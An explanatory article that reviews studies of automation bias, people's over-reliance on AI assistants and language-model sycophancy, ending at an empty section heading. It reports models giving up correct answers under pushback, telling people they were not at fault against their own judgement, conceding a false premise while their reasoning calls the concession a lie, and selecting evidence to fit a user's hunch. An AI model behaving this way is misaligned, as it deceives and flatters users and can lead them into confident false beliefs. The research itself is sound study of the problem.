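Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, for example by acting on its wrong advice or missing a problem it failed to flag. How much reliance is too much depends on how reliable the system is and how well the person would do alone. Someone who is right 46% of the time alone and can't tell which of an assistant's answers are wrong will do better by following the assistant if it is right more than 46% of the time.

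The results of experiment 1 can be used to work out when access to the assistant pays. If it is right with probability *r*, and people go on using it as they did in the experiment, their expected accuracy is

0.710r + 0.315(1 − r)

When *r* is about 0.36, this equals the 45.8% accuracy that people achieved alone. Even the sabotaged assistant, which was right about half the time, improved accuracy on average. With an assistant that was right 95% of the time, accuracy would be about 69%. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational and may be the best policy when the system is statistically superior.

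Participants in these experiments probably also expected the assistant to be about as reliable as the chatbots they already knew, but the experimenters made it less reliable without telling them. Such experiments can show that an assistant's wrong answers cause people to make mistakes, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. If errors were rarer, people might check less and catch a smaller share of them.

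*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned money. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI was almost always wrong, and they acknowledge that the effect might differ with an AI that is usually right. With a reliable assistant, repeating its answer would often be better than saying "I don't know".

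Failing to check an answer is a mistake only when the check is worth the effort. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time and a wrong answer would cost the user £200, a check that always finds the error is worth up to £10. Some checks are quick. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the assistant answers that the ball costs 10 cents. The user can see in a few seconds that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. But checking a legal argument may take longer than writing it.

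Continuing to follow a source despite good reason to distrust it is stronger evidence of error. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first experiment, students learned the right answer after each conversation. In one group, the model was wrong in all of the first four conversations, yet 61% of the students still adopted its answer on the fifth question.

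The researchers had chosen a fifth question that each student felt very unsure about. They estimated that, across all the groups, about 40% would have switched answers by chance. The remaining difference is hard to justify. If an adviser is always wrong about two-option questions, its advice is useful only for ruling out an option, and four errors in a row are at least a reason to ignore it. This is over-reliance on an adviser, but not necessarily automation bias, since the instructions did not say that the adviser was an AI.

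Without feedback, students had little chance to learn how reliable the model was. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and had some of them hold the same kind of conversations. This time, the fifth question was one the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the model argued for the wrong answer. Among students who received feedback, 67% gave in when the model had previously always been right, and 21% when it had always been wrong. Among those who didn't, 38% and 48% gave in, a difference that could be due to chance.

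The students could sometimes recognise a false argument. In the first conversation, when the model disagreed with them about something they felt sure of, they adopted 84% of the right answers it argued for and 57% of the wrong ones. On questions they were very unsure about, they were not clearly more likely to adopt the model's answer when it was right. People may therefore be worst at spotting an assistant's errors on the subjects where they most need its help.

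### Overestimating one's own performance

People who work with an assistant also have to judge the result. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. In their second study, 245 people had to consult GPT-4o at least once on each problem, while 207 worked alone. The researchers promised participants extra money for accurately estimating their own scores.

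| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4o | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Alone | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

The assistant raised people's scores by 3.6 points but barely changed how much they overestimated those scores. This shows that people failed to correct for the assistant's mistakes, even when paid to judge accurately, but it does not support the claim that AI makes people overrate themselves more.

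Participants in the first study may have overrated their own scores because they overrated the assistant. After the test, the 246 participants guessed that GPT-4o alone would have solved about 18 of the 20 problems, but it averaged 13.65. Most participants (59%) described relying heavily on its answers, often by pasting the problem into the chat, so their own scores depended largely on its accuracy. The same estimate might be too low for a current model, which would probably solve nearly all such problems.

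People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, though the correlation was weak (0.21). Confidence in an answer was a weak indicator of whether it was right, averaging 82% for right answers and 77% for wrong ones.

Fernandes and colleagues also looked for the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least able people overestimate themselves most. They conclude from a statistical model that the effect disappeared when people used AI. The lowest scorers in the first study still overestimated by more than the highest, but a general tendency to guess high can produce that pattern alone, because someone who scored 16 out of 20 has less room to overestimate than someone who scored lower. Access to the same assistant also brought people's scores closer together, so there were smaller differences in ability for them to misjudge.

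People sometimes underestimate themselves after using an assistant, rather than overestimate. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups predicted their scores on a later six-question test, and on average every group predicted too low. Those who had used an assistant without any special feature were 0.53 questions too low on average, and those who had worked without AI were 0.93 too low. The differences between the groups could be due to chance. The test's difficulty may explain the contrast with Fernandes and colleagues' results, since people tend to underestimate their scores on easy tasks.

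### Whether the assistant's answer anchors the user

A user who sees the assistant's answer before forming a view might anchor on it. A researcher could test this by asking one group for their own answers before showing them the assistant's, showing another group the assistant's answer straight away, and comparing the groups' final answers. Both groups would end up with the same information, so a consistent difference between their final answers would be an error however reliable the assistant was.

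Steyvers and colleagues had people read the model's answer to each multiple-choice question before giving their own, and 82% of their answers agreed with it. Jones and colleagues had everyone answer first. Neither team varied the order, and their questions and models differ too much for a comparison of the two studies to show whether order affects agreement. People who don't know the subject and sensibly defer to the model would also agree with it often.

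Jones and colleagues tested something close to a pure anchor. Instead of having a conversation, some students saw only a message stating which answer was correct, without reasons. On the question they had been almost certain about, 17% adopted the wrong answer in the message, compared with 42% after a conversation. Most of the assistant's influence therefore came from the conversation rather than from seeing its answer. The result might be different for people who have no answer of their own to weigh against the assistant's.

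### Remedies and their costs

Users who answer before seeing the assistant's view can at least notice a disagreement. Steyvers and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that make people think for themselves, can reduce over-reliance on AI. But all the students in the study by Jones and colleagues answered first, and many still abandoned a correct answer. Answering first also takes time and helps little if the user has no idea of the answer. It could backfire if it makes people more confident in a wrong answer, since students who were more confident in their first answer were harder to persuade.

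Another remedy is to prompt users to reflect on their own thinking. This might be necessary because instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally makes people slow down and check, according to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026). Fernandes has also called for platforms that encourage reflection, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, feedback of this kind reduced how much work people handed over to the assistant, but it did not significantly improve their predictions of their own scores or their ability to tell which of their answers were right. Relying less on an assistant is useful for learning but may be a disadvantage when the user needs the right answer quickly.

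Matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence takes much less effort from the user but more from the developer, because Steyvers and colleagues' method runs the model twice, once to measure its confidence and once to write the explanation. The method also works only if the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Shortening explanations is easier and might reduce unwarranted trust, although some users need to see the reasoning so they can check it.

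Better wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, people who rejected the model's answer chose a correct replacement 33% of the time, while the rejected answer was correct 39% of the time. Learning that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user can look up the correct one, ask someone else or put off the decision.

A general warning is easy to give but seems to achieve little. Jones and colleagues told students that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. In the experiment without feedback, 89% still adopted the answer of an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four. All the students received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether they would have trusted the adviser even more without it.

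Feedback on specific answers is best supported by evidence, but someone has to know the right answers. A company could include questions with known answers in its employees' work with an assistant, then show them where the assistant was wrong. This would take working time, and employees would learn how reliable the assistant is only on that kind of question. The outcome of advice about a career or a relationship may take years to appear and may have many causes besides the assistant's answer.

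## How a user's biased message changes the reply

Users also influence the answers they later judge. For example, many traffic lights detect waiting cars with sensors that respond to metal, but some people believe the sensors weigh the cars. A user may include this belief in a question as a false premise: "How heavy does a car have to be to trigger a traffic light?" Another user might state it as an opinion: "I think traffic lights weigh the cars. How do they know one is waiting?" If the assistant correctly answers that the sensor detects metal, the user may push back with "Are you sure?"

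A user's biased reasoning earlier in the conversation can also affect the reply. Suppose a user says that his last three home repairs overran but the next will go smoothly because he is keener this time, then asks how long to allow for a new bathroom. He hasn't suggested a figure for the assistant to agree with, but his optimism might still make its estimate too short.

People show biases when they make decisions in a chat. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), 1,648 people made classic test decisions through a chatbot. They showed framing and status quo biases, some of which were stronger after a conversation that was hard to follow. The chatbot supplied the slanted wording, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people bring biased reasoning to a chat themselves.

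### Nine user biases and nine model biases

Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested whether biased reasoning in a user's message makes a model's decisions more biased. They covered nine biases: anchoring, availability, confirmation, framing, in-group bias, loss aversion, status quo bias, the bandwagon effect (adopting a view because many people hold it) and the planning fallacy (expecting one's plans to take less time and money than they will). They paired each bias in the user's message with each bias in the model's decision, using 300 prompts for each of the 81 combinations, or 24,300 in total.

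A language model wrote the messages, and three other models checked them, with no human review. Each message had to sound natural and express the intended bias more clearly than any other bias, and at least two of the three models had to name the bias without being told what it was.

Weerasekara and colleagues then had eight models make decisions taken from Malberg and colleagues' tests under three conditions, with no earlier message, after a neutral message and after a biased one. They used only the size of the bias score, so a shift in the opposite direction to people's counted as much as one in the same direction.

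Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.350 with no earlier message, 0.436 after a neutral message and 0.401 after a biased one. The changes were therefore:

- effect of having any earlier message: 0.436 − 0.350 = +0.086
- effect of the biased content: 0.401 − 0.436 = −0.035
- total: +0.086 − 0.035 = +0.051

A neutral message raised this model's score more than a biased one did. Without the neutral condition, the experiment would have suggested that biased users make the model more biased. The table gives the results for all eight models. Some totals are off by 0.001 because of rounding.

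| Model | Score with no message | Effect of any message | Effect of biased content | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | +0.086 | −0.035 | +0.051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.424 | +0.061 | −0.039 | +0.022 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.367 | +0.046 | −0.007 | +0.040 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | +0.052 | −0.018 | +0.033 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.342 | +0.058 | −0.028 | +0.030 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | +0.025 | +0.009 | +0.034 |
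| GPT-4o | 0.378 | +0.019 | −0.020 | 0.000 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | −0.101 | +0.037 | −0.064 |

Biased messages raised the bias score in six of the eight models compared with no message, but in five of those six, a neutral message raised it by more. Compared with a neutral message, biased content lowered the score in six models, though the drop in Qwen2.5 could be chance. Biased content clearly raised the score only in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that model was still less biased after a biased message than with no message.

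It is unclear why a neutral message had such a large effect. The conversations were longer than the single prompts and included the model's acknowledgement of the message, and either difference could have affected the decision. More erratic answers would also raise a score that ignores direction. Jain and colleagues (2025) report a similar effect in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Some models agreed with users more after earlier conversation that did not come from the user, with an increase of 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

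The effect of biased content also varies a lot from case to case, which the average doesn't show. For Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the neutral message with a biased one lowered the score in 30.6% of cases, raised it in 26.4% and left it unchanged in the rest.

Users' biases did not generally produce the same bias in the model. For example, a user who dwelt on possible losses did not make the model especially averse to losses. In Llama 3.1 8B, biased content changed the score by −0.020 on average when the message and the decision involved the same bias, and by −0.026 when they involved different ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, and matching biases did not have a larger effect in the other seven models either.

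Planning optimism was the only bias that consistently rose above its no-message level in every model, whichever bias the user expressed. There is also some evidence that optimistic messages raised it more than other biased messages did. In seven models, this difference was larger than in any of the comparison cases, but with only eight comparisons per model, the evidence from any one model is weak. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an optimistic timetable sounds ordinary, whereas more obvious bias triggers resistance that models learn in training.

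All eight models date from 2024, and the experiment covered only one exchange before each decision. Its results may not hold for current models or long conversations.

### How often opinions, false premises and pushback change an answer

In other experiments, a single sentence from the user sometimes changed a large share of a model's answers. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that "Are you sure?" made chat models abandon between 10% and 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which this challenge changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks.

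Llama 3.1 8B, whose bias score fell when the neutral message became a biased one, often gave up correct answers in a test of sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used only questions that the model answered correctly even after the researchers swapped the options. At least one of several wrong opinions changed Llama's answer on 32.8% of these questions, so a single opinion would have less effect. Pushback without any argument changed its answer on 38.6%. The same pushback changed only 10.7% of Mistral 7B's answers and 0.8% of Gemma 2 9B's.

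In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 tests on 11 newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In one set, a model judged whether someone in a short story had acted wrongly, then answered again after one line from the user. In the control version, the model answered again without that line, because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure. The table shows how many percentage points more often four of the models changed their verdict with the user's line than without it.

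| Model | User is fairly confident of the opposite verdict | User mildly questions the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Claude Opus 5 did not change its answers. Across ten of the models, how easily a model changed its answer when the user stated an opinion was almost unrelated to how easily it did so when the user challenged it without stating one. A developer who tests only with "Are you sure?" could therefore wrongly conclude that GPT-5 mini is hard to sway.

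An opposing opinion had a much larger effect on models whose earlier verdicts were inconsistent. Huang and Zhang had each model judge every story 21 times before showing it the opinion. The effect was about 40 points larger on stories where at least four of the 21 verdicts differed from the rest than on stories where all 21 agreed. But the opinion still made Claude Sonnet 5 change its verdict 17.5 points more often on stories it had judged the same way every time.

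Current models usually correct a false premise in their first reply. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial models 100 questions with false premises. The first reply failed to state the correct position in 2% of cases for GPT-5.6 Terra, 3% for Claude Sonnet 5, 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Models may do worse when asked to work from the premise rather than explain it. *It agrees because you pushed back* cites a 2025 test in which GPT-5 tried to prove 29% of the false mathematical statements it received.

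The models often abandoned their corrections when the user kept disagreeing. Tang and colleagues had another model play a user who never conceded and made a new argument each time. Failure usually meant that the model asserted the false premise as its own view. Within five replies, between 25% (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 51% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the conversations had ended in failure. Within 25 replies, the range was 65% to 97%. These figures include failures in the first reply. Few real users would argue for that long, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with a human reader on only 86% of a sample of these replies.

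One of the 100 premises was the belief that traffic-light sensors weigh cars. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and still rejected the belief in its ninth reply, but accepted it in its twelfth. In its written reasoning, the model described this agreement as a lie and planned to add a correction, but the reply didn't include one. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the failures they analysed. Judging by the written reasoning, then, the user had not persuaded the model in many of these conversations.

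### Why the two sets of results are compatible

A user's opinion can change an answer substantially without increasing the bias score. Weerasekara and colleagues compared the control and treatment answers after the same message, so if the message shifts both answers in the same direction, the shifts largely cancel out.

Suppose a model allocates 40% of a budget in the control version and 60% in the treatment version. The difference divided by the larger answer gives the bias score:

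(60 − 40)/60 = 0.33

Now suppose that the user's enthusiasm for spending raises both answers by 20 points:

(80 − 60)/80 = 0.25

The bias score falls even though the user has moved every answer by 20 points. A sycophancy test would detect this shift because it compares answers with and without the user's opinion. So the drop in bias scores that Weerasekara and colleagues found after biased messages is not evidence that the models resisted their users.

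The two kinds of message also gave the model different things to agree with. In a sycophancy test, the user names an answer or disputes the model's answer. Most of the biased messages were about a way of thinking, which does not necessarily favour a particular option in a later decision. For example, a message that shows loss aversion may not favour any option in a decision about advertising.

A common push may not cancel completely in practice. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* describes the paired score in its main text, but its appendix also describes marking each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 against a list of unbiased and biased answers. A push towards the biased option would raise this second score.

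### Telling sycophancy from proper updating

An assistant should sometimes change its answer when a user disagrees, because the user may know better. It should give the disagreement more weight when the user is better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 80 are right. An expert challenges 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 4 of the 80 right ones, so 75% of the answers she challenges are wrong. Someone who knows nothing about the subject challenges 5 of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones, a quarter of each, so only 20% of the answers he challenges are wrong. Both users may write "Are you sure?", but the assistant should seriously doubt its answer only when the expert asks. In practice, it may not know which user is asking.

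Counting only the right answers that a model abandons makes every change of mind look like a fault. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) recommends that testers also report how often the model corrects its wrong answers, and check whether the two effects break even before they call pushback harmful. Pushback improves overall accuracy if

(wrong answers challenged × share corrected) > (right answers challenged × share abandoned)

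In the example of the uninformed user, an assistant that abandons 10% of the challenged right answers loses two, and has to correct 40% of the challenged wrong answers to make up for this. With the expert, correcting just over 3% would be enough.

When Huang and Zhang repeated their test with arithmetic questions, two models responded in opposite ways to a user who disagreed with them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, by 51 percentage points. It usually worked through the problem again before changing its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. In one case, it said it was recalculating, showed no calculation and switched to the wrong answer. Measuring only how often the models changed their answers would make both behaviours look like the same fault.

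However, a model must decide whether to change its answer without access to the correct one. It may follow good evidence to a wrong answer or accept a baseless claim that happens to be true. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, therefore judge a change of answer by how well the information the model had at the time supported it. They gave four recent models factual questions along with a claim that a particular wrong answer was correct, and varied only who made the claim.

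The models followed the claim far more often when it came from a credible source, such as a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool, than when the user made it. They also followed sources with higher stated accuracy more often. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. These results are what proper updating would produce. But the models also followed an unsupported claim more often when the user presented it as their own than when they attributed it to a friend or another person. This difference is the clearest sign of sycophancy here, because neither version of the claim came with evidence.

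To test whether the models were trying to please users, Shapira and colleagues told each model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's wrong claim had about the same effect in both cases. The researchers conclude that models give users' factual claims too much weight as evidence, rather than saying one thing to users while holding another view. But they told the models in both cases that only factual correctness counted, which may have removed any reason to please the user. Their conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning that Tang and colleagues read, where models often kept the right answer while conceding to the user. The dozen rounds of argument in that study may affect models differently from a single wrong claim.

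Models may also handle judgements about the user's own behaviour differently from factual questions. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models on people's accounts of their conflicts, comparing each model's independent judgement with its reply to the person involved. The models often judged that someone was in the wrong but told that person otherwise, while the reverse was much rarer. If both prompts give the same account, new evidence can't explain the change, so comparing a model's judgements with and without the writer as the audience is a useful test for flattery.

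### Remedies within one exchange

A user who turns a claim into a neutral question gives the assistant no opinion to agree with. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues tested this in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. They started with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each as ten claims. The claims varied in how certain they sounded, whether they began with "I" or "the user", and whether they were positive or negative.

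GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version of the message ten times, and two models graded the answers for five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement. Questions produced almost no sycophancy. Claims scored 24 percentage points higher, and scores rose with the user's certainty. Claims beginning "I am convinced that" produced more sycophancy than those beginning "I believe that", which produced more than plain statements.

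The effect of certainty may depend on the task. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports the reverse order in five models that handle images and text, with plain statements having the most influence and convictions the least. This may be because "I believe" marks a claim as an opinion, while a plain statement presents it as fact.

Dubois and colleagues then had a model turn each claim into a question before answering. The results below are on the scale of their statistical model, where higher numbers mean more sycophancy.

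| Remedy | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| Telling the model to answer "without being sycophantic" | 0.51 |
| Having the model rewrite the claim as a question, then answer it | 0.16 |
| Having one model rewrite the claim and another answer the question | −0.55 |

Rewriting the user's claim as a question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when the answering model never saw the original claim. Users can also rewrite their own claims, for example by asking "Do traffic lights detect cars by weight?" instead of stating that they do.

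Part of the improvement follows from how the graders scored the answers, because a model can hardly agree too much with someone who hasn't expressed a view. The questions also had no clear right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the replies became more accurate. It used only single messages written by a model, and it tested two models from 2025 and one from 2024.

A neutral question can also leave out useful evidence. If an engineer writes that she installed the sensor at a particular junction and that it weighs cars, the assistant should consider this. A rewriting step that reduces her message to "Does the sensor weigh cars?" discards the best evidence available. She could ask the neutral question first, then describe what she installed and ask whether that changes the answer.

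Instructions and changes to the model can also make it less responsive to good evidence. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted a suggested answer that contradicted their own. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of users' suggestions and 98% of those from credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted only 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from credible sources. A test that measured only sycophancy would rank Opus 5 far ahead, even though it rejected many well-supported corrections.

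Instructions not to defer to the user made the models change their answers less in response to both users and other sources, even though the instructions didn't mention other sources. In two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers also switched off 1,000 of the billions of parameters, choosing ones that supported sycophantic answers. The models then deferred to users less, and their general abilities hardly changed, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. About a third of those parameters were also among the 1,000 that the researchers found when they searched for parameters that supported updating from reliable sources.

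Letting the model finish its reasoning seems to avoid some of this trade-off. *Room to Reconsider* found that when models could not finish their reasoning, reducing sycophancy also reduced self-correction. When they could, the two were no longer linked, and self-correction became the larger effect. Shapira and colleagues had models answer with only an option's letter, so their results may exaggerate how closely sycophancy and useful updating are linked in ordinary conversation.

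A user who doubts an answer can ask the assistant to work through the whole problem again, without suggesting what the result should be. Asking for the working at the start may also help. In a small test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Huang and Zhang placed a complete calculation in the model's first answer. Pressure from the user then raised the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers by only 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 17 to 32 points when the first answer gave just the result. Huang and Zhang could not confirm this benefit on new problems. A flawed calculation also made the model less likely to give up a wrong answer when the user questioned it, so the working is most useful to someone who can check it.

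## How a user's belief grows in conversation with an agreeable assistant

An assistant that leans towards a user's opinion can make the user more certain of it. Suppose a woman suspects that her local restaurant has got worse and asks an assistant whether other people have noticed. The assistant quotes two bad reviews. Both are real, but it might have quoted good ones if she had said the food was better than ever. She treats the reviews as independent support for her hunch. The next day she asks why the restaurant has become so bad, which gives the assistant a stronger opinion to agree with.

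### Evidence chosen to fit a hunch

Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that this loop can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. In their model, the user states a belief, and the assistant replies with the kind of evidence one would expect if that belief were true. The user then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming the evidence is a fair sample of the world.

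Suppose that three quarters of new reviews would be bad if the restaurant had gone downhill, and one quarter if it hadn't. The woman thinks it 60% likely that it has. By Bayes' rule, a bad review raises her belief to 82% and a good one lowers it to 33%. If the restaurant is in fact as good as ever and the assistant picks a review at random, she has a 25% chance of seeing a bad one. Her belief after one review will then average

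0.25 × 82% + 0.75 × 33% = 45%

so she has moved towards the truth. Now suppose that the assistant picks a review to suit what she says. Batista and Griffiths assume that people voice an opinion as often as they believe it, so she complains 60% of the time and praises the restaurant 40% of the time. Her chance of seeing a bad review is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.55, and her belief will average

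0.55 × 82% + 0.45 × 33% = 60%

which is where it started. The answer is the same whether or not the restaurant has changed, because its real quality no longer affects which reviews she sees.

Individual users' beliefs move away from 60%, though. The more firmly a user believes that the restaurant has gone downhill, the more often she complains and the more bad reviews she sees. After many rounds, about 60% of such users would be almost certain that it had gone downhill and the other 40% almost certain that it hadn't, but as a group they would be no nearer the truth.

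The group's average stays the same only because users sometimes voice the opinion they think less likely. If the woman always voiced the opinion she thought more likely, her belief would average 70% after one reply. The group's average would then move towards what most members already believed, whether or not that was true.

### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 people with a version of Wason's number puzzle in which the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Everyone started with 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. An assistant running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another set of numbers, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. Wason's students had proposed their own sets.

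| How the assistant chose the numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no instructions on which to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

For a fifth group, the researchers told the assistant to praise people's thinking enthusiastically but did not tell it which numbers to choose. Of that group, 11.8% found the rule.

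People who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as those with the ordinary assistant, a difference too large to put down to chance. The most direct test of the theory compared people who saw sets that fitted their guess with people who saw sets that contradicted it. The first group found the rule less often, but the difference of 5.7 points could be due to chance. People with the ordinary assistant did 8.2 points worse than those who saw contradicting sets, but this difference was significant only on the one-sided test the researchers had planned in advance.

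A set of numbers that contradicts one guess can suggest another wrong one. In the researchers' example, a person guesses "increases by 2" and the assistant shows 2, 8, 14. That rules out steps of two, but the person may now guess that the numbers go up in equal steps. A random set such as 14, 2, 40 rules out many patterns at once.

The ordinary assistant raised confidence by only 5.4 points out of 100. Most of the difference between the groups arose because confidence fell sharply among people who saw random numbers. Most of these people still hadn't found the rule after three rounds, but they had good reason to doubt their guesses.

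Dropout was also higher in the random group, where 16.1% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw sets that fitted their guess. If the people who left were stuck, the result overstates how much random numbers helped. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because even if 16% of the group had left without finding the rule, the discovery rate would still have been about 25%.

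It is harder to tell whether the ordinary assistant was being sycophantic, because a set such as 8, 10, 12 is an obvious continuation of 2, 4, 6 whatever the person has guessed. Batista and Griffiths mention several other possible causes, including that the model may take a stated guess as a request to check it. The experiment didn't include a group whose assistant chose numbers without seeing the guess, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

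### How a rational user becomes sure of a falsehood

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated the loop over long conversations. Their model applies to any question with two possible answers. In the restaurant example, where the truth is that the restaurant is fine, each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that the restaurant has gone downhill, she says so with probability 0.7 and otherwise says that it is fine.
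2. The assistant draws two new reviews. Each is good with probability 3/5 and bad with probability 2/5. If the restaurant had gone downhill, these probabilities would be the other way round.
3. The assistant replies with one review. With probability π, it gives whichever review best supports the user's opinion, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise, it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
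4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the assistant is impartial.

A bad review is 1.5 times as likely if the restaurant has gone downhill as if it hasn't (3/5 divided by 2/5). Each bad review therefore multiplies the odds that it has gone downhill by 1.5, and each good one divides them by 1.5. A user who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, and needs odds of 99 to 1 to be 99% sure. After *n* more bad reviews than good ones, the odds are

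1.5ⁿ to 1

This comes to 86 to 1 when *n* is 11 and 130 to 1 when it is 12, so twelve net confirmations are enough, even if no single reply is very persuasive.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 values of π, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This was very rare with an impartial assistant (below 0.8%, based on the model's probabilities). With an assistant that always supported the user's opinion, it happened half the time. The other users became sure of the truth, but only by luck, since the replies no longer depended on the facts. Even when π was 0.1, significantly more users became sure of the falsehood than with the impartial assistant.

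The researchers also simulated an assistant that made up reviews at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but fewer than the sycophantic assistant did at every value of π above zero, so invented reviews alone don't explain the effect. Random errors partly cancel out, whereas errors that match the user's opinion accumulate.

#### An assistant limited to true facts

Chandra and colleagues found that stopping the assistant from inventing anything reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the assistant could still choose which true review to mention.

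In the model, when the restaurant is fine, at least one of the two reviews is bad 64% of the time, so an assistant that always picks a supportive fact can usually show a bad review to a user who complains. If she praises the restaurant, she gets a bad review only when both are bad, which happens 16% of the time. A user who is 50% sure the restaurant is bad and complains half the time therefore sees a bad review in 40% of replies, the same rate as with an impartial assistant. If she is 90% sure, she sees one in 59% of replies. Once her belief passes about 71%, true reviews move her away from the truth more often than toward it.

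These probabilities imply that roughly one trusting user in seven would become 99% sure of the falsehood if the assistant always selected its facts this way. That is far fewer than the half misled by an assistant that could invent reviews, but far more than an impartial one would mislead. Checking the assistant's claims wouldn't help the user, because they would all be true.

#### A user who knows about sycophancy

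Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the assistant may be sycophantic but not how often. She first treats every value of π as equally likely, then learns about the assistant and the restaurant together. If its replies keep agreeing with whatever she has just said, she gives them less weight.

The informed user was much harder to mislead. When the assistant could invent reviews, it produced false certainty significantly more often than an impartial assistant only when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values of π, the user could detect the sycophancy. Selecting true facts was harder to detect and misled the user more often than inventing reviews did.

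Such a user begins undecided, correctly understands how the assistant works and updates correctly, so when she is 99% sure, she should be right 99% of the time. Averaged over the values of π she considers possible, at most about 1 in 99 such users can become 99% sure of a falsehood. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a very small increase in risk could affect many people when a product has a billion users. But almost all the danger in their model comes from the trusting user's one false assumption, that the assistant chooses its evidence impartially.

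A user can therefore fall into the loop without any cognitive bias. The trusting user is wrong only about where the evidence comes from, like someone who takes a company's brochure for an independent review. She doesn't look for flattering evidence, ignore unwelcome evidence or reason badly.

The simulations can't show how often this happens to real people. The simulated user learns about the restaurant only from the assistant, while a real person could eat there or ask a friend. Chandra and colleagues put π at 50% to 70% in leading models, based on an earlier study of medical and mathematical questions. But according to Batista and Griffiths, models in that study switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases, and the study measured how models responded to disagreement, not how they selected evidence.

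### What the user's own biases add

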